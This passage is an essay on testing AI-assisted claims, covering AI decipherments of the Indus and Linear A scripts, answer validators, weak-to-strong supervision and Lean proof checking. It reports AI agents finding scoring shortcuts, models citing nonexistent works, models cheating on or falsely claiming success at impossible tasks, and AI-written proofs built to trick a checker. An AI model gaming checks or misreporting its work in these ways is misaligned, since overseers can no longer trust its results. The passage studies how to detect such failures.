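Rao and his colleagues replied in 2009 by measuring the signs' conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the next sign is once you know the current one. In a rigid code the next sign is almost fixed, and in a random sequence it could be anything. Languages fall in between, and so do the Indus signs. Nair gets a similar value but does not think it settles the dispute, because critics had shown that sequences that don't encode language can fall in the same range.

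In *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, Raghavendra (2026) built a much more detailed example, a computer-generated corpus called SIGIL with 3,000 inscriptions from an imaginary administration. A seal might name a god, a guild, a rank and an allowance of goods. Every inscription has a meaning, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. The corpus has 419 different signs, and the average inscription is 4.6 signs long.

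SIGIL's conditional entropy is between those of English letters and English words, and a published classifier labelled it syllabic writing. Like the Indus inscriptions, SIGIL uses a far smaller set of signs at the end of a text than at the beginning. Raghavendra designed SIGIL with these statistics in mind, so it isn't evidence of how common such systems were in the ancient world. But it shows that the statistics alone can't establish that the Indus signs record a language.

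Raghavendra then had a program "decipher" SIGIL. The program gave each sign a letter and looked for the key that let the most inscriptions split completely into dictionary words. It also worked out a key from part of the corpus and tried it on inscriptions it had set aside:

| Language | Inscriptions read, whole corpus | Inscriptions read, set aside | Average for random keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.0% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
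| Sanskrit | 88.1% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Tamil | 67.7% | 44.1% | 9.5% |

All three readings are wrong, since there is nothing to read. Yet each did far better than random keys, even on inscriptions the program had not used, because those inscriptions contain the same common signs in the same combinations and short strings of letters are easy to split into words. Success on unseen inscriptions is therefore weak evidence for a reading if they closely resemble the ones used to produce the key.

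Disagreement among the keys was a better warning that they might be wrong. With looser spelling rules for Sanskrit, the program derived six keys, each from a different random sample of the corpus. Each key produced readings for more than 93% of the inscriptions, but the six agreed on only 9% of the sign values. If the keys were correct, they should have been much the same whichever sample the program used.

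### How Raj and Claude read the seals

Raghavendra published in August 2026, three months before Raj, and was testing an earlier Sanskrit reading. The test still helps in judging Raj's claim, because Raj's case also depends on how well different languages fit.

Raj told National Geographic that he began by asking Claude to decipher the script. Claude answered that this was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Ventris had deciphered Linear B without one, and asked how he had done it.

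The preprint imitates Ventris, who had a grid that limited his choices before he gave most of the signs a sound. Raj instead starts by assuming that most Indus signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles. He sees a regular pattern on the seals, with an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. Claude judged what each sign depicts, such as a fish, and translated the word into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a group of languages from central and eastern India. It then chose Tamil because it judged that Tamil proper names best fitted the seals.

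Raj says he can now read 150 signs, which account for 86% of the legible signs on the seals. This percentage only measures how common the 150 signs are, so someone who gave them meanings at random would also "read" 86%. In SIGIL, 51 signs cover 80% of the corpus.

There is probably enough text to test a key of this kind, if Raj applies it strictly. Suppose each of 150 signs could plausibly show any of three things, and Tamil had four words for each thing. Each sign would then have 12 possible readings, and specifying a key for all 150 would take about 540 bits. The catalogue contains roughly 14,500 sign occurrences, and 86% of them is about 12,500. If each sign always has the same meaning, the text needs only about 0.04 bits of redundancy per occurrence to rule out the wrong keys.

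But names may not supply even that much. English surnames include Fish, Stone, Hill, Wolf and King, so someone who read the seals as English names would seldom find a clearly impossible combination. More text would then not expose a wrong key, as with Láng's lists of nouns.

The result also depends on who compiles the lists of names, because a longer list produces more chance matches. With 150 words there are 22,500 possible pairs. If the list for one language contains 2,000 of those pairs and the list for another contains 200, about 9% of random pairs will match a name in the first language and fewer than 1% will in the second. The first language will then fit the seals much better, even if the carvers spoke neither.

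### What the two controls can detect

As a control, Raj scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again. This would catch a method that can read anything.

But a wrong reading can also do badly on scrambled seals. Four different signs can be arranged in 24 orders, and only one of them fits Raj's pattern of opener, middle, count and closer, so scrambling breaks the pattern on most seals whatever the signs mean. It would do the same to SIGIL, whose inscriptions also follow a fairly regular order. The control can therefore show that sign order matters, but not that Claude gave the signs the right meanings or that they record a language.

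Comparing Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda was a second check, but a comparison like this always ranks one language first, even if none is correct. In SIGIL, Sanskrit ranked first when the program used the whole corpus, and English ranked first on the inscriptions it had set aside.

Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that choosing "picture-friendly" names could produce the desired result. According to National Geographic, he ran Japanese through Raj's code and found that the same seal could be read in Japanese too. Japanese is a good choice because nobody thinks the people of the Indus cities spoke it. It also has many suitable names, such as Yamada, which combines "mountain" and "rice field", and Ishikawa, which combines "stone" and "river".

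The Japanese reading shows that the code can find names that aren't there. The seals could still be in Tamil, since a bad method can arrive at the right language. Raj claims that Tamil fits better than its rivals, so the damage to his case depends more on whether Japanese fits as many seals as Tamil than on whether it fits one. If Garlapati picked the Japanese names to suit the pictures, the comparison with Tamil is less fair, but it shows how much the result depends on the list of names. Raj would then have to explain how he and Claude chose the Tamil names.

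Garlapati concluded that "the Indus script has not been cracked", and on the evidence available on 4 December 2026 he was right. Rao, more diplomatically, told National Geographic that scholars shouldn't dismiss new methods out of hand, but that the methods need rigour and peer review.

A better control for Raj's method than scrambling would be to shuffle the 150 meanings among the signs, so that the fish might now mean "jar". The order of the signs and the repeated sequences would stay the same. If Tamil names fitted a thousand shuffled versions about as well as the original, the pictures would have contributed nothing. For a fair test, somebody who doesn't know which names Raj is looking for would have to decide what each sign depicts. Otherwise the original meanings might fit better only because Claude had picked them to suit Tamil.

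Claude's preference for Tamil also adds little to the case scholars have made for Dravidian. They have argued for decades that the fish sign can mean "star", because the Tamil word *mīn* means both "fish" and "star". Claude presumably learned this argument from their books, so its preference is not independent evidence.

### Linear A and the Semitic theory

Scholars are in a better position with Linear A, which people in Crete used from about 1800 to 1450 BC. It shares about 60 syllable signs with Linear B, so scholars can pronounce many of the words if the signs kept their sounds, but they don't know what most of the words mean.

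Cyrus Gordon, an American scholar of Semitic languages, began to work on the problem in December 1956, when he got his copy of Ventris and Chadwick's book on Linear B. He applied its sound values to Linear A. The Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?* gives his best examples:

| Linear A word | Evidence for its meaning | Gordon's Semitic comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *qa-pa* | Picture of a pot | Akkadian *kappu* |
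| *su-pu* | Picture of a pot | Hebrew *sp* |
| *ka-ro-pa* | Picture of a pot | Akkadian *karpu* |
| *su-pa-ra* | Picture of a pot | Ugaritic *spl* |
| *ku-ro* | Stands at the end of accounts, as a total | Semitic *kull* |
| *ya-ne* | Written on a wine jar | Hebrew *yayin* |

Pictures limit what the words can mean, as they did on the tripod tablet, and a match as long as *ka-ro-pa* seems unlikely to be luck. But languages easily borrow names for vessels and goods. English has "carafe", which probably comes from Arabic, and the words for wine are similar in Hebrew, Greek and Latin. Gordon's examples could therefore show that the Minoans traded with Semitic speakers, not that they spoke a Semitic language. *Ku-ro* is harder to explain as a trade word, but it could more easily match by chance, because it has only two consonants and the script doesn't distinguish *r* from *l*.

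Most scholars did not accept Gordon's theory. Some thought the language was related to Hittite, and others thought there was too little evidence to decide. One of Gordon's students wrote the Society's article and attributes the rejection to a prejudice that Semitic peoples belonged in the desert and not at sea. Such a prejudice would not justify rejecting the theory, but the possibility of borrowing is a good reason to doubt it.

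Elizabeth Barber raised a further difficulty in 2023 on Language Log. Semitic languages put the basic meaning of a word in its consonants and much of the grammar in its vowels. In Arabic, for example, *kataba* means "he wrote" and *kitab* means "book". Each Linear A sign stands for a consonant and a vowel, so a scribe would start these two words with different signs, and a reader might never notice that they were related. A decipherer therefore needs more text to establish a Semitic reading. Barber also noted that Linear A had gained too little new text since 1974 for a proof.

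### One sign in a prayer

Di Mino is a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist in New York's Hudson Valley. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a 16 June blog post by a social acquaintance of his, reports that he started in January and had his main insight on 22 May. The insight concerned a prayer formula that recurs, with small changes, at sanctuaries across Crete.

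One version begins with *a-ta-i-?-wa-ja*. The question mark stands for sign 301, which doesn't occur in Linear B. Di Mino read it as *na*, which gave him the consonants *n-w-y* (*j* stands for the sound of *y*), a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He then found that the whole formula resembled later Hebrew prayers, though it addressed a goddess. By June he had proposed readings for 40 signs, including 13 with no accepted sound, and a list of 408 words with English translations.

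The root is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Di Mino had to supply only its first consonant. Hebrew has several other roots of the form *?-w-y*, so a solver who expected a Semitic verb was quite likely to find one. These roots, which dictionaries list with a final *h*, include *q-w-y* ("to hope"), *l-w-y* ("to join"), *ṣ-w-y* ("to command") and *r-w-y* ("to drink one's fill"). Specialists call this text the Libation Formula because it appears on vessels for drink offerings, so "to drink one's fill" would suit it at least as well as "to dwell".

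In a thread on the online forum Hacker News, which Frontpage reproduces, the blog's author recalled that Di Mino had run about 100,000 simulations with Claude's help to check that he hadn't just been lucky. To test this, the simulations needed to count every root that Di Mino would have accepted as a success. If they counted only *n-w-y*, they would have made a lucky match seem much less likely than it was.

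A commenter in the same thread pointed out that Linear A already has a sign for *na*, which it shares with Linear B. This doesn't rule out Di Mino's value, since a script can have two signs for one sound, as Egyptian did for *t*. But he would need to show that Minoan scribes used his sign and the established one interchangeably, for instance by finding the same word spelled both ways.

The list of 408 words is hard to test with so little text. *Cracking the code* (Adkins 2026), an article by a doctoral student at Dublin City University, puts the whole corpus at about 7,500 characters, or about 18 for each word on the list. If the words average three signs, each could occur only about six times even if the corpus contained nothing else. But much of the corpus consists of names, numbers and goods, and a word that occurs only once can be given any meaning that fits its one sentence. Adkins warns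 that almost any theory will produce a few matches in a corpus of this size.

Claude contributed less to this claim than to Raj's. Di Mino used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write programs that searched and organised the texts, but he made the Semitic comparisons himself. Stuff, a South African site that reprinted Adkins's article in September, clarifies this in a correction. In the Long Now Foundation's *The Codes AI Can't Crack*, the AI researcher Yannis Assael explains that deep neural networks are badly suited to lost scripts because they need so much data. Di Mino avoided this problem because he didn't train a network on the inscriptions, but he still needs more text to check his answer.

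In June the AI Clambake post said that linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work. A few days later the post's author wrote on Hacker News that his was still the only account of the work and that he hoped this would change within weeks. The September reprint of Adkins's article describes the claim but reports no verdict from the reviewers. Other scholars have little to test until Di Mino publishes his nine-page draft with the full table of signs.

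Adkins also writes that there is no way to check a reading of Linear A short of a time machine. This is true of most of the 408 words, but some other parts of the claim can be tested. Di Mino says he has found the sounds of five Linear B signs that nobody could read. Linear B records Greek, so specialists can try his values in words they already partly understand and see whether Greek words appear. This would test only those five signs, not the Semitic theory, but a failure would be easy to see.

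Arithmetic provides another check. Several Linear A accounts end with *ku-ro* and a number, which is often the sum of the numbers above it, or off by one. Anyone can therefore confirm that *ku-ro* means something like "total" without knowing how to pronounce it or what language it belongs to. Woods and Jemelka, who use Claude and OpenAI's tools in their own Linear A project, have released only results that pass checks against the tablets. So far these are modest findings that other people can check, such as the layout of accounts, sums and possible names.

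### The elliptic-curve seeds

Readers can judge Claude's October 2026 answer about the seeds of the US elliptic-curve standards without weighing up roots or lists of names, because Valsorda's own program starts from a clock time and produces the published seeds. This check doesn't depend on whether Claude is reliable or how many wrong ideas it tried first.

Valsorda could run the procedure from the supposed cause to the published number, which nobody had managed to do with the joke sentence. Raj and Di Mino can only work backwards from the signs to a meaning, because even if a Minoan priest did pray about a dwelling, that doesn't determine which signs he would have carved. The totals in Linear A are the closest equivalent to the seeds, because the entries in an account determine what number should appear beside *ku-ro*.

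The table compares the three claims as they stood in early December 2026. "Not tested" means none of the accounts discussed here describes such a test. The seeds are by far the best established, although nobody used them to predict anything new. A chance match of 160 bits is so unlikely that the other tests hardly matter.

| Test | Indus seals as Tamil (Raj) | Linear A as Semitic (Di Mino) | Origin of the seeds (Claude) |
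|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | High: what a sign depicts, which word to use, which names count | High: sound of sign 301, which root to accept, which Semitic language to compare | Low: about 39 bits of choice against 160 bits in each seed |
| Controls | Scrambled seals prove little; Japanese also gave a reading | About 100,000 simulations, with no published details | Not tested, but the chance of an accidental match is about 1 in 2^121 |
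| New predictions | Not tested | Not tested; the five Linear B signs would allow it | Not tested; the seeds were already public |
| Independent agreement | Not tested | Not tested; reviewers had the work in June | Passed: Valsorda's own program gave the same seeds |
| Consistency across texts | Claimed for nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions | Claimed for 408 words, many of them probably too rare to check | Passed: one procedure gives all the published seeds |

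## Does success on solved problems show that a method works on unsolved ones?

Nobody can check Siva Raj's readings of the Indus seals, but he could have first tried his method on a script that scholars already understand. If it had correctly read Linear B tablets as Greek, people would have had some reason to take its Indus readings seriously. AI researchers often test a method this way on problems with known answers, then rely on it for problems without them.

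Testing a method on solved problems shows whether it works on unsolved ones only if the two groups are alike in whatever makes the method succeed or fail. They differ in at least one way, since people have managed to solve only the first group.

### Deciphering Ugaritic and Linear B again

Ugaritic is a relative of Hebrew from the coast of ancient Syria, and scholars deciphered its cuneiform alphabet around 1930. In *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019) described a program that could match Ugaritic words with Hebrew ones, and Linear B words with Greek ones, without seeing any translations.

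The program starts with a list of unread words and a list of words in a related language, and alternates between two steps. First, a small neural network learns to rewrite each unread word, sign by sign, as a word in the known language. Then the program pairs words from the two lists, choosing the pairs that require the fewest letter changes in total. It trains the network again on those pairs and repeats the process.

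The method has to pair the lists as a whole because several unread words may resemble the same known word. Suppose word A is one letter away from X and two from Y, while word B is one letter from X and five from Y. Both are closest to X. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y and takes six letter changes in total, while pairing B with X and A with Y takes only three.

| Test | What the program had to match | Correct |
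|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic, easier | Only words with a Hebrew relative | 93.5% |
| Ugaritic, harder | 7,353 Ugaritic and 41,263 Hebrew words, many with no match | 65.9% |
| Linear B, easier | 919 words and their Greek equivalents | 84.7% |
| Linear B, harder | The same 919 words and 455 Greek names | 67.3% |

These are good results. A random pick from the 455 names would be right about 0.2% of the time, and no program had deciphered Linear B before.

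### How much help did the program have?

The program had much more help than Ventris. Luo and colleagues built in the fact that the language was related to Greek, while Ventris believed for years that it was related to Etruscan. All 455 names on the program's list occurred in the Linear B words, whereas Ventris had to guess that the tablets would mention Amnisos. Luo and colleagues had also removed words with uncertain translations, so the test left out some of the words that scholars find hardest.

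The program also relied on rules about how related languages differ. One was that matching letters usually come in the same order in both words. Without this rule, its accuracy on the harder Ugaritic test fell from 65.9% to zero. When the researchers removed the step that pairs the lists as a whole, accuracy fell to 8.6%.

Ugaritic had already been deciphered, so the researchers could choose some of the settings by seeing what worked. For example, they let each Hebrew word match up to three Ugaritic words because this gave better results. With an unread script, nobody can tell which setting gives better results.

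A year later, Luo and a partly different team made the main criticism themselves. Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020), in *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, wrote that the earlier methods relied on assumptions "not applicable to many undeciphered scripts". Those methods needed a close relative of the lost language, and they needed to know where each word began and ended. The new program could manage without either, and the team tested it on Gothic, an extinct Germanic language. The table shows how often the right word was among its ten best guesses when it knew nothing about the sounds of the letters:

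| Known language | No word breaks marked | Three-quarters of word breaks marked |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-Germanic | 82.0% | 76.1% |
| Old Norse | 21.3% | 43.5% |
| Old English | 4.6% | 25.0% |

The Proto-Germanic score is less impressive than it looks because the list of Proto-Germanic words partly depends on people being able to read Gothic. Nobody has found a text in Proto-Germanic, so linguists reconstructed it from its descendants, and Gothic is one of the most important of these. Old Norse and Old English are more like the relatives that a decipherer might really have.

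The team then tried Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that scholars can pronounce but not understand. They could check only personal names, using 64 name elements that also occur in Latin texts. The correct element was among the program's ten best guesses 60% of the time, or 75% when it used the sounds of the letters. Ten different elements chosen at random would include the correct one 16% of the time.

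The program also compared Iberian with several known languages, including Basque, and none clearly stood out. This fits the view of most specialists, who think that Iberian has no known relatives. The result is reassuring because it shows that the program does not always find a match. But a program that does so badly with Old English might also miss a distant relative of Iberian.

### Why solved scripts are a biased sample

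Scholars tend to decipher the easiest scripts. Of the Bronze Age scripts of Crete, Greece and Cyprus, Braović and colleagues list only Linear B and the Cypriot syllabary as having generally accepted decipherments, and scribes used both mainly to write Greek. If Linear A also recorded Greek, somebody would probably have read it by now.

Suppose a method deciphers 80% of scripts whose language has a close known relative and 5% of all others. If every solved script has such a relative, the method will score 80% in tests, which is accurate for solved scripts. But if only one in ten unsolved scripts has one, the method will decipher 12.5% of them (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%).

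### When the model has already read the solution

The 2019 program learned only from its word lists. A current language model was trained on Chadwick's books, online dictionaries of Linear B and many explanations of how Ventris worked. If someone asks it to decipher a famous tablet, it can reproduce the answer from its training data and present it as a discovery, with plausible steps, a problem researchers call contamination.

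Replacing the signs with numbers may not help, because a model could still recognise a well-known list from its layout and the pictures beside the words. Linear Elamite would have been a good test for a while, but Desset and his colleagues published their sign values in 2022, so newer models have probably read those too.

One option is to invent a script by taking an unpublished text in a little-known language and writing it in new signs, with spelling rules as loose as those of Linear B. The model could not have seen the solution, though an invented script may be tidier than a real one. Another option is to train a model only on texts written before June 1952 and then give it the tablets. This would fairly test whether a model could have done what Ventris did, but much less text exists from before 1952, so the model would probably be weaker than today's.

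A model that has read about Ventris may also have learned a useful technique, such as looking for place names early. That technique would help with other scripts too, so a good test should hide only the answer and let the model keep the technique.

### Five hundred unanswered questions

Testers can also avoid contamination by using questions that nobody has answered. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 of these from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites about mathematics, programming, history and other subjects.

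The researchers started with about three million unanswered questions. Filtering them by age, views and votes left 33,916. One language model then tried to answer each of these, while another estimated how likely the answer was to be right and whether an expert could solve the problem. That left 7,685, from which human reviewers chose the final 500. Some of these may have an answer elsewhere, or may never have been noticed by someone who could answer them.

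Nie and colleagues had no answer key for scoring the models, so they built validators, checks that can rule out some wrong answers but can't prove that an answer is right. In the main version, a language model reads an answer and guesses what the question was, to see whether the answer addresses the real one. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and then judges the answer as a whole. It does each step three times, and an answer passes only if all nine verdicts are favourable.

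Nie and colleagues developed the validators using 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions with known answers. The validators behaved similarly on 30 Stack Exchange questions that people had already answered.

Researchers found that as models improved, their skill at checking answers grew faster than their skill at answering. OpenAI's o3 answered only 20% of the questions on one exam correctly, but it was right 65% of the time when it judged other models' answers. This was the researchers' main reason to think that a model could usefully check answers to questions it couldn't solve.

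Accuracy is a misleading measure here because most of the answers were wrong. Judging from the published percentages, only 65 of the 500 answers in the main comparison of validators were correct. A validator that rejected every answer would therefore have been right 87% of the time, while the most accurate validator tested was right 85.4% of the time.

A more useful measure is the share of passing answers that are right, which was 31% for the main validator, using o3. The share rose to 40% when both o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to approve an answer, but this stricter version rejected three-quarters of the right answers. Adding more checks did not reliably help. When o3 did each step five times instead of three, only 26% of the answers that passed were right.

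These figures also depend on how hard the questions are. The o3 validator passed about 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones. If 130 of 1,000 answers are right, about 45 right answers and 98 wrong ones pass, so 31% of those that pass are right. If the questions are harder and only 20 of the 1,000 answers are right, about seven right answers and 111 wrong ones pass at the same pass rates, so only 6% of those that pass are right.

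### What happened to the answers that passed

The best model in the original study, o3-pro, gave answers that passed the validator on 75 of the 500 questions (15%). By 22 September 2025, people had checked 46 of these answers and confirmed four. Across all the models, 144 questions had at least one answer that passed. People had checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct answers to ten, six of which were in mathematics.

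Nie and colleagues warn that the checked answers are probably worse than the rest, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Between four and 33 (44%) of o3-pro's 75 answers are right, depending on how many of the 29 unchecked ones are.

Many of the wrong answers cited works that do not exist. The validators missed this because the models behind them weren't searching the web. The solved exam questions used to develop the validators mostly have short answers that don't need references, so they offered little chance to discover the problem before the validators were used on unsolved questions.

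The leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page had hardly changed by June 2026, and the total number of solved questions was still ten. It had added GPT-5, which got 88 answers past the validator (17.6%), more than any other model. None of those answers had been confirmed, possibly only because few people had checked them. The nine models listed are also well behind today's best, so the leaderboard doesn't show how many of the 500 questions AI could answer now.

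A weak validator may not even identify the best model. When Nie and colleagues ranked models on questions with known answers, four different models came first depending on the validator. Only the strongest validator ranked the models correctly, and without the known answers the researchers could not have known which validator to trust.

### Can a weak supervisor train a strong model?

Validators check a model's answers after it gives them. Weak-to-strong generalisation instead trains a strong model on answers from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor was trying to do without copying the supervisor's mistakes. This could work if the strong model can already do the task and only needs to be shown which task people want.

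At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

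gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the supervisor's. But students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. This result was discouraging because judging replies is the task most like human supervision of AI.

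The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they often agreed with the supervisor on more questions than it got right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must be repeating the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions.

More training could make this worse. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues could have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap by stopping training at the best point, but they needed the correct answers to identify that point.

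They also pointed out two ways their experiment might be easier than the real problem. The large model was trained on many texts by people who could do these tasks well, but no such texts exist for tasks that no human can do. And a small model's mistakes may be harder for the large model to imitate than human mistakes, which are common in its training data.

### What later studies found

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on how well the student can do. These depend mainly on the quality of the supervisor and on whether the student trains long enough to fit the supervisor's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that students rarely do as well when the supervisor has to label data unlike the data it learned from. A supervisor that learned from deciphered scripts would have this problem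 when labelling undeciphered ones.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models on a test of chat replies. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks or models. One of two methods worked on both mathematics and programming, while the other failed on programming. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they didn't adapt the method well enough, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger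 model's judgments.

The agents also found ways to score well without learning from the supervisor. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. In programming, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models' solutions were usually correct.

The agents could do this because a program with the correct answers scored their attempts as often as they liked. No such program exists for a lost script, so they could have had the same ideas without finding out which were good.

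### Putting non-experts in charge

Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiments used non-experts as supervisors instead of small models. If a method helps non-experts reach answers that specialists endorse, it might also help specialists supervise a system that knows more than they do.

The non-experts did better with help from an unreliable chatbot, but their task was easier than the one a specialist would face with a superhuman system. Other people already understood the answers, and textbooks explained the ideas behind them. Someone who knows no chemistry can often follow a good explanation of a chemistry problem. There may be no such explanation for an answer that depends on ideas no human has had.

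A version for decipherment could use cuneiform tablets that specialists have read but not yet published. Historians who can't read cuneiform would choose among several AI translations of each tablet, some with serious mistakes, and could question the AI system before choosing. The specialists would then mark their choices. This would show whether questioning the system helps people spot bad translations of a known language. It would be weaker evidence about the Indus seals, which even specialists can't read.

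### Do harder problems produce the same mistakes?

All these methods assume that mistakes on unsolved problems resemble mistakes on solved ones. Researchers can test part of this assumption by treating easy questions as solved and hard ones as unsolved.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six collections. They used a formula from educational testing:

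P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%. The researchers divided each collection of questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and sometimes made the models worse on distant ones.

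An earlier study found that training on easy questions prepared models for hard questions almost as well as training on hard ones did. Kordi and colleagues suspect that results disagree partly because other researchers used human ratings of difficulty, which had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. Their experiments used fairly small models, so larger ones may do better. But the finding about ratings is a problem for anyone who picks test cases because they seem nearly as hard as the real problem. For example, a script that is nearly as hard as Linear A for a person may be much easier for a model.

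Solved problems always have a solution, but some unsolved ones may not. The first Beale cipher may be a hoax, and the Indus signs may not be writing. A test that uses only deciphered scripts never requires a model to report that a text can't be read. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. Tests of decipherment methods should therefore include some texts with nothing to decipher, such as Raghavendra's invented seals.

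The best support for the assumption would be a record of correct predictions about harder and harder problems. Researchers could develop a validator on the easiest questions, predict how many of its approvals will be right at the next level, and then check. It is reasonable to trust the validator slightly beyond the last level tested if the predictions hold at each level, but not if its approvals suddenly get worse or it starts to miss a new kind of mistake.

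Researchers could also record a validator's verdicts on questions that are still unsolved, and score them as people find the answers. The UQ project already has hundreds of such verdicts from 2025. But people will probably solve the easier questions first, so a good score on those could overstate how well the validator does on the rest.

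## Can a person check an answer in small steps instead of as a whole?

People who solve a cipher customarily publish the key with the solution, so that anyone can test it on a passage the solver did not choose. James B. Ward, who introduced the public to the Beale treasure in the 1880s, appeared to do this. He printed the decoded text of the second sheet of numbers and named its key, the US Declaration of Independence. To use it, a reader numbers the words of the Declaration and replaces each number in the cipher with the first letter of the matching word.

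Láng recounts that several cryptologists tried this and got something far from the clear message Ward had printed. Copies of the Declaration differed in small ways, such as whether the printer had set a phrase as one word or two, and each difference shifts all the later numbers. Beale had also miscounted many times. To get his clean text sixty years later, Ward must have used the same version as Beale and repeated Beale's counting mistakes, yet he mentioned no difficulty. The simplest explanation, which nobody could have found just by reading his solution, is that Ward wrote the cipher himself.

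Who chooses the passages matters. Suppose a key produces nonsense in one passage out of ten. A solver who picks the examples can avoid those passages, but 20 passages picked at random will include at least one 88% of the time. The person picking them doesn't need to know how to break ciphers or have time to read the whole text.

People can check an AI system's answer in small steps if they can state exactly what it claims and split the claim into parts they can check, and if a wrong answer would fail at least one of those checks. A proof, a calculation or a timetable can meet these conditions. It is much harder to see how an explanation of why a city fell could.

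### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof already consists of small steps. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the steps in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

In December 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which one of its internal models had found. The conjecture is about the four-dimensional version of a ball's surface, which is a two-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that another space can match this four-dimensional sphere in two senses. They match topologically if their points can be paired up in a way that is continuous in both directions, and smoothly if some such pairing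 also has no kinks. The conjecture was that every space that matches the sphere topologically also matches it smoothly. OpenAI's model constructed an exotic sphere, which matches only topologically, and one such space is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The Lean code is too long for most people to read. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) describes a search of 327,902 lines of it for ways to cheat. For example, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Lean will treat the step as proved. The search found no such gaps and no extra axioms. GeekRadar reports that a public build ran the proof through Lean, which accepted it using only the standard axioms.

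A reader who trusts the kernel can skip almost all of this code, but somebody still has to read the theorem's statement, because Lean can't check whether it means what mathematicians intended. OpenAI adapted its statement from one in Mathlib, Lean's main public library of mathematics. According to Go Check Yourself, the statement covers every smooth four-dimensional space that is Hausdorff and homotopy equivalent to the sphere. "Hausdorff" means any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap, and homotopy equivalence is a looser kind of matching that allows parts of a space to shrink or slide together.

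Without the Hausdorff condition, the conjecture would be false for a trivial reason. Take an ordinary four-dimensional sphere and add a second copy of a small patch, joined to the original along half of the patch. Every point still has a neighbourhood that looks like ordinary four-dimensional space. The loose half of the copy can slide back onto the sphere, so the new space is homotopy equivalent to the sphere. But where the two copies separate, some pairs of points have no disjoint neighbourhoods, so the new space is not a sphere. If OpenAI had left out the condition, its model could have submitted this example, and Lean would have accepted it as a disproof.

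Definitions that appear only inside the proof matter less. Even if one of them is strange, the theorem holds as long as the definitions in its statement are right.

The Lean theorem is also narrower than the six papers released with it. It establishes that an exotic sphere exists, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many. The lead paper detects exotic spheres with a tool called Khovanov homology, but the Lean proof instead counts monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations. Morrison (2026), who helped invent the method used in the lead paper, regrets in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the paper's argument has no Lean proof yet. Morrison has posted a plan that breaks the argument into separate items and invited others to use their AI systems to work on them. Each contributor can prove one item without following the rest.

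An AI system might also try to trick the checker. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to exploit bugs or mislead the reader. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", it recommends that people write the statement themselves and give it to a tool called Comparator together with the submitted proof. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox so that malicious code can do no harm. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a pass guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement, uses only the permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel. The guarantee assumes that the sandbox and the kernel have no relevant bugs.

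People can guard against a bug in the kernel by running a second kernel written by someone else. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented the first complete alternative to the official checker for the current version of Lean. It was 20% to 50% slower, but fast enough to check all of Mathlib.

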